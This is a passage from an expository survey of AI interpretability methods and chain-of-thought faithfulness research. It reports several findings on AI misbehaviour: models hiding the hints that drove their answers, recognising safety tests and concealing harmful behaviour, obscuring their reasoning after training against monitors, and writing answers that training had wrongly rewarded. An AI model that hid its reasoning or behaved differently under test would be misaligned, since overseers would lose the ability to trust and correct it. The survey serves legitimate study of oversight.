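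The researchers tested the largest replacement for an 18-layer model on prompts where the original predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The two models had the same top prediction on half of these prompts. The replacement is therefore too inaccurate to explain a particular answer, so the method makes two corrections for each prompt. It adds error terms equal to whatever the transcoder missed, and it copies the original's attention patterns and holds them fixed. These corrections force the replacement's output to match the original's exactly, so the match isn't evidence that the two models reach the answer in the same way.

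An attribution graph is a diagram of how the corrected replacement processes one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active internal features, the error terms and the likely outputs. An arrow's strength is its source's activation multiplied by a weight. If the "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to the "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. Error terms have arrows going out but none coming in, so the graph cannot show what produced them.

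Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. The resulting graph gets a completeness score, which measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from something other than error terms. On one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and scored 0.70, while a graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87. The researchers then grouped similar nodes by hand.

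### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between the two cities.

In the graph, "Dallas" activates a group of internal features for Texas. The word "capital" activates a group that promotes naming a capital. Both groups then activate "say Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin bypasses Texas, so the model appears to use both routes at once.

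The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku completed the sentence with something other than a capital. In the most persuasive test, they swapped the Texas group for California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento".

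Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before running these tests, which makes it harder to adjust the explanation to fit the results. But their intervention method forces some of the effects inside the model to match the graph, so they rely most on changes in the model's answer, which the method doesn't force.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that attribution graphs gave the researchers "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

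### What the graphs miss

Many failures come from holding the attention patterns fixed. When Haiku completes a passage about visiting Aunt Sally that ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph shows that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model chose B because B was the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

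Unusual text causes a different failure. When the researchers gave Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, it refused, but they could not trace the refusal to its source because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. This is a serious weakness for safety work, since attackers write unusual text on purpose. A graph also omits inactive features by default, so it can miss the cause when a model gives a false answer because something suppressed its "can't answer" feature.

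Ameisen and colleagues also measured how far the replacement's behaviour diverges from the original's. They made the same change in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably from layer to layer, so a long chain of arrows is less trustworthy than a short one.

### Are the internal features really the model's?

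In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one MLP layer of the open model Llama 3 8B, only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared between runs. If the autoencoders had recovered the concepts that the model uses, they should have found the same ones. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an autoencoder's features as a useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

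Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the internal features that reappear between runs contribute most to rebuilding activations and predicting text. The unstable ones matter little individually, and many respond to rare details of spelling or wording. Groups of them can still cover the same region of the activation space in each run, just as two maps of a town can agree about where everything is while using differently rotated grids. This gives more reason to trust the dictionary of features as a whole than to trust the label on a particular unstable feature.

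A second test checks whether autoencoders find the right concepts in data where those concepts are already known. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, some much more common than others. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most common.

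The researchers then trained autoencoders on real language models with some parts fixed at, or held near, random values. These did almost as well as fully trained ones:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the activations | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

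Partly random autoencoders can still learn more than the name suggests. In one version, each direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its random start. In thousands of dimensions, that is enough to reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with almost any target, whereas two random directions would have a similarity close to 0. Other versions fixed either the encoder's or the decoder's directions and trained the rest. The results undermine the practice of citing such scores as proof that the internal features are real, though they don't prove that trained autoencoders learn nothing.

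Researchers also use those scores to choose between designs. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to improve that choice, applying eight measures to more than 200 autoencoders. One measure tests whether changing a few internal features can make a model place Paris in Japan while still answering that Parisians speak French. Designs that rebuilt activations slightly less accurately sometimes separated concepts much better, so rebuilding accuracy, the traditional measure, had been a poor guide. Simpler methods beat the autoencoders on several of the tasks.

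Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, concluded that two of SAEBench's measures should not be used, because at some settings their scores fell as training progressed. Chanin also trained four similar designs three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores reliably distinguished the designs, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. A developer who runs the benchmark once on similar designs may therefore be picking a winner by chance.

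### Do they beat simpler tools?

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether an imperfect dictionary could still help detect harmful requests to the open model Gemma 2 9B. They compared it with a linear probe, which adds up the raw activations using weights learned from labelled examples. They trained both methods on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others, including some that disguised harmful requests in new ways.

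The linear probe coped better with the new disguises than detectors based on a few internal features. The researchers had expected the opposite, because detectors with few features would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. The probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one more than 99.9% of the time, even in the new test set. Detectors that used five or more features came close, but usually did slightly worse. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

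The autoencoder helped find a flaw in the training data. Only the harmless prompts contained questions, so one of the best internal features for separating the two classes was one that responded to question marks. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) obtained similar results on this kind of task with simple alternatives in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers recall that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong rival method.

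Sam Marks of Anthropic disputed what the DeepMind experiment had tested. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce better detectors than a linear probe, which has the advantage of labelled examples. In his view, interpretability matters most when no available data separates wanted from unwanted behaviour. For example, if gender and profession always go together in a dataset, a classifier trained on it might infer people's professions partly from their gender. A person could read the labels of the internal features and switch off those related to gender, without any examples that separate gender from profession.

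Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well on that task, which weakens the example but not the general argument. One respondent questioned whether the problem would arise in practice, since developers could put the same effort into collecting better data. Both sides largely agreed that autoencoders resemble other clustering methods and are unlikely to reveal a model's "true" concepts. They are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses for someone who will test those hypotheses in another way.

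DeepMind's team has since moved further from the goal of complete understanding. In a talk on *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda cited Anthropic's work on whether a Claude Sonnet model recognises that it is being tested. In that work, steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations, had worked better than more complex methods.

### Reading the words a model could say

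Anthropic's most prominent interpretability paper of 2026 uses no learned dictionary to find its directions. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words that the model is disposed to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, it averages how a small change in the residual stream h(ℓ) affects the final residual stream at the same and later positions:

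J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

lens(h(ℓ)) = softmax( W_U · norm( J(ℓ) · h(ℓ) ) )

The model's own matrix, W_U, converts the final residual stream into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging over a thousand prompts removes effects peculiar to any one of them. The result is a ranked list of words for each layer and position.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while silently working out 3² − 2. None of the arithmetic appeared in the output, but while the model was writing "crookedly", the lens showed words about arithmetic in early layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last layers, it showed the next piece of the word being copied.

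The researchers also tested whether changing these directions changes what the model reports. When they asked Sonnet to think of a sport and replaced the direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model named rugby. Across many categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's top five outputs in 88% of trials. They then split the model's broader representation of each concept into two parts. The part the lens can express accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the other part.

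Some of this success is expected, because the lens selects directions by their effect on words. The contrast between 59% and 5% is more informative, because both parts came from the same representation and the researchers applied them at equal strength. The researchers argue that these word-like directions resemble the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available for conscious report. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

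The lens covers at most 10% of the variation in the activations, gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in its basic form misses concepts that need more than one token. In another experiment, "past" never appeared in the lens while Sonnet correctly continued a story in the past tense, but it did appear when Sonnet was asked when the story took place. The model can therefore use information that the lens doesn't show, so someone checking its behaviour can't rule out a trick just because a word such as "trick" doesn't appear.

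The presence of a word can still be a useful warning. During safety tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" or "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised a test. When the researchers removed the directions for those words, the model could show harmful behaviour that it had otherwise concealed. Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists behind the workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they note that the paper was still changing during their exchanges with Anthropic, partly in response to their questions. They acted more as reviewers than as independent testers. *J-Space*, published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model.

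### Models that describe activations

A more direct approach trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. In December 2025, Adam Karvonen, James Chua and colleagues called such models activation oracles. Their oracles could recover information a model had learned from further training, even when the prompt did not contain it, and matched or beat earlier methods on most of their tests.

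An oracle's answers are easy to read, but they can be plausible and wrong. The oracle is itself a language model, so it can produce a fluent guess from general knowledge when the activations don't contain the answer. Its user needs a separate test, such as changing the activations and checking whether the oracle's description and the studied model's behaviour change together.

Developers have begun to report such work in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes cases in which the model worked out a correct answer but kept writing a different one that training had mistakenly rewarded. In some of these cases, internal features labelled "panic" and "anxiety", among others, were active, which helped the researchers find and describe a training fault. It is much harder to establish whether the labels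 are accurate, as it is for any automatic label.

### From understanding to proof

A few researchers have tried to use their understanding of a network's internals to prove how it behaves. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues did this in 2024 for tiny transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. With four numbers between 0 and 63, a program can prove how accurate the model is by running it on all 16.8 million possible lists. Checking every list becomes impossible when the lists are longer, so the researchers looked for shorter proofs that used what they knew about the model's mechanism.

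If an attention layer reliably favours larger numbers, for instance, the proof can bound how strongly it does so and avoid checking most lists individually. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, but a more faithful account of the mechanism raised the guaranteed accuracy. This is a demanding test of an explanation, because a wrong one produces a weak bound or no proof. The main obstacle was that small, patternless deviations from the explanation added up, much as errors grow in attribution graphs.

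*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) looks for a circuit, a part of the network that is enough to produce a given behaviour, and uses a verifier to prove that the circuit matches the whole network throughout a range of inputs. The circuit resembles an abductive explanation, with network components in place of input features. The experiments used image models small enough for current verifiers, and nothing similar yet exists for a commercial language model.

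### How mature are tools that read a model's internals?

1. Does the output carry a guarantee? No, apart from the proofs for very small networks. Interventions can support a particular claim, such as the step from Dallas to Texas, but they don't show that the account is complete.

2. What is the largest model handled? Anthropic has applied the Jacobian lens to commercial models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In both cases the tools recover only part of what happens inside.

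3. Is there maintained software that outsiders have tested? Yes, for models with public weights. TransformerLens gives researchers access to a model's activations, and Neuronpedia lets them browse internal features and graphs in a web browser. Anthropic released a library for attribution graphs with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The package, *circuit-tracer*, can also change internal features and show the effect on the output. Neuronpedia hosts replications by researchers from five organisations. Outsiders cannot repeat the experiments on Claude itself without its weights.

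4. Is use on a deployed system documented? In part. Anthropic uses these tools in tests before release. Google DeepMind reported in January 2026 that its work on probes had informed misuse detectors in the public versions of Gemini, but a probe only raises an alarm and doesn't explain it. At Barclays, Hariom Tatsat and Ariye Shater proposed using internal features to monitor language models in finance in *Beyond the Black Box* (2025). Their paper demonstrates the idea and doesn't document a system on which the bank relies.

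## Is a model's own account of its reasoning an explanation?

A language model's account of its reasoning can contain evidence about how it reached an answer, but it often omits things that affected the answer. Many researchers treat it as an explanation anyway. In *CoT Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so.

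### Before the answer and after it

Each token that a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so a chain of thought written before the answer can affect it. If the model has written that 17 × 24 is 408, it can use that number later without working it out again.

A justification that a user requests after the model has answered cannot have affected the answer. The model produces it from the question, the answer and whatever remains of the earlier computation in its activations. It has also learned from many texts in which people justify similar answers, so it can write a plausible justification without any access to the computation that produced its own.

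Anthropic's attribution graphs show that when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one route through the network estimated the size of the sum and another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, Haiku described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares such answers with the false reasons people give for their own choices.

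Reasoning that comes before the answer can also be misleading, because the answer may already be fixed before the model writes the steps that lead to it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work that calls such text "performative". *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested for this by cutting the reasoning short or adding a mistake to it. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably had little effect on it. The paper found less faithful reasoning on easier versions of addition tasks, and often in larger models. Replacing the reasoning with rows of full stops did not improve accuracy over answering directly, which suggests that the benefit of reasoning comes from its content and not just from the extra computation.

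Even when the written reasoning affects the answer, a later account may omit it. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that sentences inserted into a model's reasoning shaped its output, but the models did not disclose them. One such sentence was an instruction to leave out Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name.

### The hint test

Researchers usually don't know the true reasons for a model's answer, so they introduce one themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option the model didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the change. A judge, usually another language model, then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint and relies on it.

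Suppose a model answers 200 questions with four options each. With the hint, it switches to the hinted option 50 times, and 20 of those chains of thought disclose the hint:

disclosure rate = disclosed switches / all switches to the hinted option = 20/50 = 40%

Some switches would have happened without the hint, because a model can answer differently when asked twice. Suppose it also switched 10 times in total to the two options that were neither its original answer nor the hinted one. That is five per option, so about five of the 50 switches to the hinted option probably happened by chance. Removing them gives 20/45, or 44%.

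The rate doesn't show how often hidden influence occurs. A second model that switches only five times and discloses the hint once has four undisclosed switches, compared with the first model's 30, yet it scores lower, at 20%.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. For example, they suggested an answer in the prompt, or arranged the worked examples so that the correct option was always in the same position. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested answer or the usual position, but their explanations didn't mention these cues. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* points out that this refutes the idea that the question affects the answer only through the written reasoning. The reasoning could still have had some effect.

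In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. They used six kinds of hint:

- a user's suggestion
- an earlier answer attributed to the model
- a small square marking the hinted option
- an answer in the question's metadata
- leaked grading code
- a message about unauthorised access to the answer

When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it.

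### Newer results, and trouble with the judges

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 models with public weights, using 498 questions and more explicit hints. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times and disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, with no strong relationship to size. They also varied by type of hint:

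| What the hint claimed | Switches | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

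DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study. The wording of the hints may explain part of the difference, but scores also depend on the judge. When Young used keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate rose to 82.6% on the same responses. The ranking also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B placing seventh under one method and first under the other.

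A July 2026 replication from Redwood Research, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, covers 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 family. DeepSeek-R1 looked far more faithful than Anthropic had reported when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but its score was close to Anthropic's figure when the judge was the older Claude 3 Opus. No ground-truth labels show which judge is right, so a disclosure rate is hard to interpret without knowing which judge produced it.

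Anthropic's 2025 system cards described hint tests as uninformative because newer Claude models rarely used the hints. Redwood found that all ten Claude models it tested still followed hints, although newer ones did so less than older ones. The newest GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints relatively often but rarely mentioned them. However, developers release only summaries of the reasoning of many recent models, including these, so the summaries may have omitted mentions of the hints. An automated research system ran the experiments, and the human author was about 85% confident in the basic conclusions.

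Users who read only the final answer are even less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rough keyword count, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress this information, but they may leave it out of a short reply to a multiple-choice question because nobody asked for it.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for models that gave the same answer to contradictory questions, with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not fully so.

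### When the model has to write the steps down

A network with a fixed number of layers can carry out only so many sequential steps before it produces a token. For a longer calculation, the model has to write down intermediate results, in a text called a chain of thought, and use them as input. This text must then contain part of the computation, so a reader can learn something from it even if it is incomplete. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities and risks of AI models, therefore recommends treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than a narrative. METR concluded from its experiments that the text might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice.

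Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this argument in 2025 with hints that took several steps of arithmetic to use, and found that undisclosed influence disappeared. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, an August 2026 replication, extended the test beyond Google's Gemini models. With simple hints, the rate at which models followed the hint without disclosing it was above the no-hint baseline by 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, models chose the hinted option about as rarely as they did without a hint.

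*Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (Duzan and Cooper Stickland, 2026) tested whether a monitor could detect ordinary influences on a model's choices by reading its reasoning. Seven models were given everyday choices, such as which flight to book, with an irrelevant detail mentioned in passing. The detail changed between 31% and 53% of the choices, depending on the model. The monitor knew which detail to look for, but detected its influence in only 16% of the changed choices. When the developer instructed the models to focus on practical factors, detection fell to 5%, although the detail changed the choices almost as often.

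The researchers then hid the detail in a chain of facts. For example, one company operates the airline, another handles its baggage, that company relies on a third, and so on until reaching one that withheld overtime pay. Detection rose from 12% to 51% for the details they could rewrite this way. Six links were enough to make most models write out the steps, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15. If stronger models can reason further without writing, fewer tasks will force them to write out their reasoning. Detection also depended on the task. When the models chose software libraries for a coding job, the monitor detected 93% of the influences without such a chain.

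Necessary reasoning can still omit an important influence. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this with thyroid diagnoses that a small model, Qwen3-8B, almost never got right without written reasoning. They removed one fact about the patient from the prompt and measured how often the model still gave the correct diagnosis:

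minimum share influenced = (accuracy with the fact − accuracy without it) / accuracy with the fact

If accuracy is 50% with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least 20% of the correct answers. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and an entry called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned that either had influenced the answer.

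These facts seem to affect the answer mostly by changing the written reasoning, even though the reasoning doesn't name them as reasons. To check whether the model instead applied them after it had finished reasoning, the researchers took reasoning written without the fact and added the fact only when the model was ready to answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

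Bürger and colleagues suggest that a chain of thought reliably reveals an influence only when the model needs many consecutive steps to process it. That would explain why Emmons's multi-step hints were visible and a patient's sex was not. If they are right, a refused loan applicant can't rely on the chain of thought to reveal sex discrimination, because a model can be biased by someone's sex without a long calculation. The experiments covered only models with up to 31 billion parameters, so the size of the problem in larger models is uncertain.

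### Can models report their internal states?

A model's justification of an earlier answer would be more credible if the model could observe its own activations. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by injecting concepts into Claude models. In one case, he recorded the activations for text in capital letters, subtracted those for a control text, and added the difference to the model's activations. He then asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 reported one and linked it to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept.

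Lindsey set four criteria for introspection. The model's report must be accurate, must depend on the internal state it describes, and must not be inferred from the model's own earlier output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in that state, and not merely turn the state into words. He had only indirect evidence for the last criterion. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions, and he calls the ability "highly unreliable".

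Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection. In their tests, models could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a change to the input, so they may only be detecting that something is unusual. In another kind of experiment, models had to predict labels based on their own hidden states, and classifiers that saw only the input did equally well. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) addresses part of this objection by changing the hidden states but not the visible text. The models' reports changed too, which supports a causal link between the hidden states and the reports.

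General anomaly detection doesn't easily explain how Opus named the right concept. But noticing a planted concept is much simpler than identifying which of many influences led to a decision. Lindsey also warns that the models may have made up the other details in their reports. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, argue that a model's description of its own creative process is not introspection. They accept a more modest case, in which a model correctly inferred its temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is.

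### Why the text may become less informative

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that the chain of thought of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to avoid detection. OpenAI found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions overall, and found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

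Training is one reason for that fragility. If a developer penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating on a test, the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2025 that training models against a monitor that read their reasoning led them to obscure it. After such training, a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was before.

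Anthropic said in its *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) that it still did not train on the model's chain of thought. This removes direct training pressure on the text, but the text can still become harder to read. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for *Claude Fable 5* and Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

### How mature is self-explanation?

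1. Does the output carry a guarantee? No. A disclosed influence is useful evidence, but the absence of one proves little, especially if the influence needed no written steps.

2. What is the largest model handled? There is no limit, since the model writes the account itself. OpenAI monitors the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model. But outsiders often receive only a summary.

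3. Is there maintained software that outsiders have tested? The explanation needs no separate software. Independent groups have tested the accounts of dozens of models, and Young, Bürger and colleagues, and Duzan and Cooper Stickland have all published their code. They do not share a standard judge, so their percentages are hard to compare.

4. Is use on a deployed system documented? Yes, for monitoring. OpenAI checks chains of thought during internal use of Astra and runs a parallel system on outside customers' sessions in which the model uses tools. This looks for misbehaviour and does not show that the text is a faithful explanation for users.

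## How can an explanation tool be tested?

Explanation tools are hard to test because researchers rarely know a model's true reasons. Developers can check a classifier's answers against labelled examples, but no dataset lists the correct explanations of a large network's outputs. Researchers therefore alter the input or the model and see what changes, or test the tool on models whose reasons they can establish in some other way. All of these tests can give a bad explanation a good score.

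### Deleting the important features

A deletion test removes the features that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the model's output changes. If the ranking is right, the output should change more than when the tester removes features at random.

A network needs a value for every feature, so the tester must replace a deleted one with something, such as grey for a pixel. A photograph with thousands of grey pixels looks unlike anything in the training data. As *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) points out, the output may change because the input is unfamiliar, not because the missing pixels mattered.

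Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tester deletes the pixels that an explanation method ranks as most important from every image in the dataset, trains a new network on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because training involves chance, the tester repeats it five times for each explanation method and each share of pixels deleted. In a trial on artificial data, a deliberately bad ranking put the useless features first. The retrained models lost no accuracy until 75% of the features had been deleted and the deletions reached the useful ones. The test therefore correctly identified the ranking as bad.

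But the retrained networks are not the network that the explanation described. *GANMEX* (2020) notes that ROAR mainly indicates how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. The earlier model, for example, used only income, although the same applicants also had a company pension. If the tester deletes income from every record and retrains, the new model can use the pension instead without losing accuracy, so an explanation that correctly ranked income first gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed.

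ROAR also favours blurry explanations. In an experiment on small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation* found that accuracy held up until 70% of the pixels had been removed when integrated gradients chose them, but fell sooner when the choice was made by Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions. The researchers suspected that smoothness helped Grad-CAM, so they smoothed their own method's maps, and its score rose to about Grad-CAM's level. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias of this kind in both ROAR and ROAD, a variant that avoids retraining. A likely reason is that a network can estimate a few scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, but not a whole missing patch. A developer could therefore raise a tool's score by blurring its output, even though blurring adds no information about the model.

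### Scrambling the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a simpler test for the heat maps that show which pixels mattered to an image classifier. If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change when random numbers replace the network's weights. For example, the gradient of the model f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is (w₁, w₂), so an explanation that reports the gradient changes with the weights. They randomised all the weights at once, then layer by layer until every layer was random, then one layer at a time with the others left as trained, and compared the maps before and after. In another version, they compared maps from a normal model with maps from one trained on shuffled labels.

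Two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did badly. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), summarising the finding, says their maps did not depend on the model's parameters or its training data, although both had scored well on other measures. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the outline of the object in the picture, but it would trace the same outline for an untrained network.

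Later work made the test's results less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that they depend on the task. If each picture contains a single object, a trained network and a random one might both produce maps that highlight it. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one model to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation passed this modified test because its maps highlighted the object each model used. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome can also depend on how the tester randomises the weights.

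Failing the test is still a reason for suspicion, but the test is easy to pass. Even a program that used the weights only to seed a random-number generator would pass every time. Korznikov and colleagues applied the same idea to language models by comparing trained autoencoders with partly random ones, and found that the usual scores for these tools hardly changed.

### Collections of tests

Two open-source packages let developers run many such tests at once. Quantus has dozens of measures for evaluating feature scores and heat maps, including faithfulness, robustness to small changes in the input, and simplicity. OpenXAI also provides datasets, trained models and public rankings. Some of its models are logistic regressions, whose coefficients serve as the correct answer.

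These packages make comparisons repeatable, but they can't show which measure to trust. Richard Tomsett and colleagues found in 2020 that measures of heat maps were often inconsistent with one another, and that small choices in how to compute them could change the result. The tests described above also give conflicting results. Integrated gradients change when the tester scrambles the weights, but they did poorly under ROAR on the small photographs. With dozens of measures available, a developer can probably find one on which a new tool scores best, so a published ranking is more convincing if the researchers chose the measure beforehand.

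### Checking against exact explanations

When a solver can handle the model, testers can compare a tool's explanation with a correct answer. They use the solver to check whether the set of features the tool reports is sufficient for the prediction.

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) used this check on LIME and Anchors and concluded that such explanations are "rarely globally correct". Marques-Silva later used the same kind of check to find counterexamples to Anchors, but these could include applicants who could not exist.

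*Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) tested SHAP, Anchors and LIME on decision lists, boosted trees and small neural networks with binary weights. It excluded inputs as impossible if they contradicted rules extracted from the data. The share of correct explanations was mostly above 80% for SHAP, 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME, so even with impossible inputs excluded, more than half of LIME's explanations could be wrong.

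A tool can get a high percentage by listing too many features, because an explanation that names every feature is always correct, since no other input matches it. In the same study, the vast majority of the correct explanations contained features that the solver could remove. LIME and SHAP give every feature a score, so a tester has to decide which scores are high enough to count before the solver can check the explanation. SHAP's formula wasn't designed to pick out a sufficient set of features, so a failed check doesn't show that the software miscalculated. The results also don't show how often the tools are wrong about networks too large for a solver to check.

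### Planting a mechanism

Researchers can test tools on larger networks if they build part of the answer into the network. For *MIB* (the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark), Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained one model to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" using a circuit they had specified. Each tool ranked the network's connections by importance. The score is the chance that a connection inside the circuit outranks one outside it. The best method, which uses integrated gradients, scored 0.81, and a random ranking scored 0.44.

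The benchmark also covers four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, whose true circuits nobody knows. There the tester keeps a proposed circuit running normally and gives the rest of the network activations from a contrasting prompt, for example one with the names swapped. The circuit's faithfulness is

f = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )

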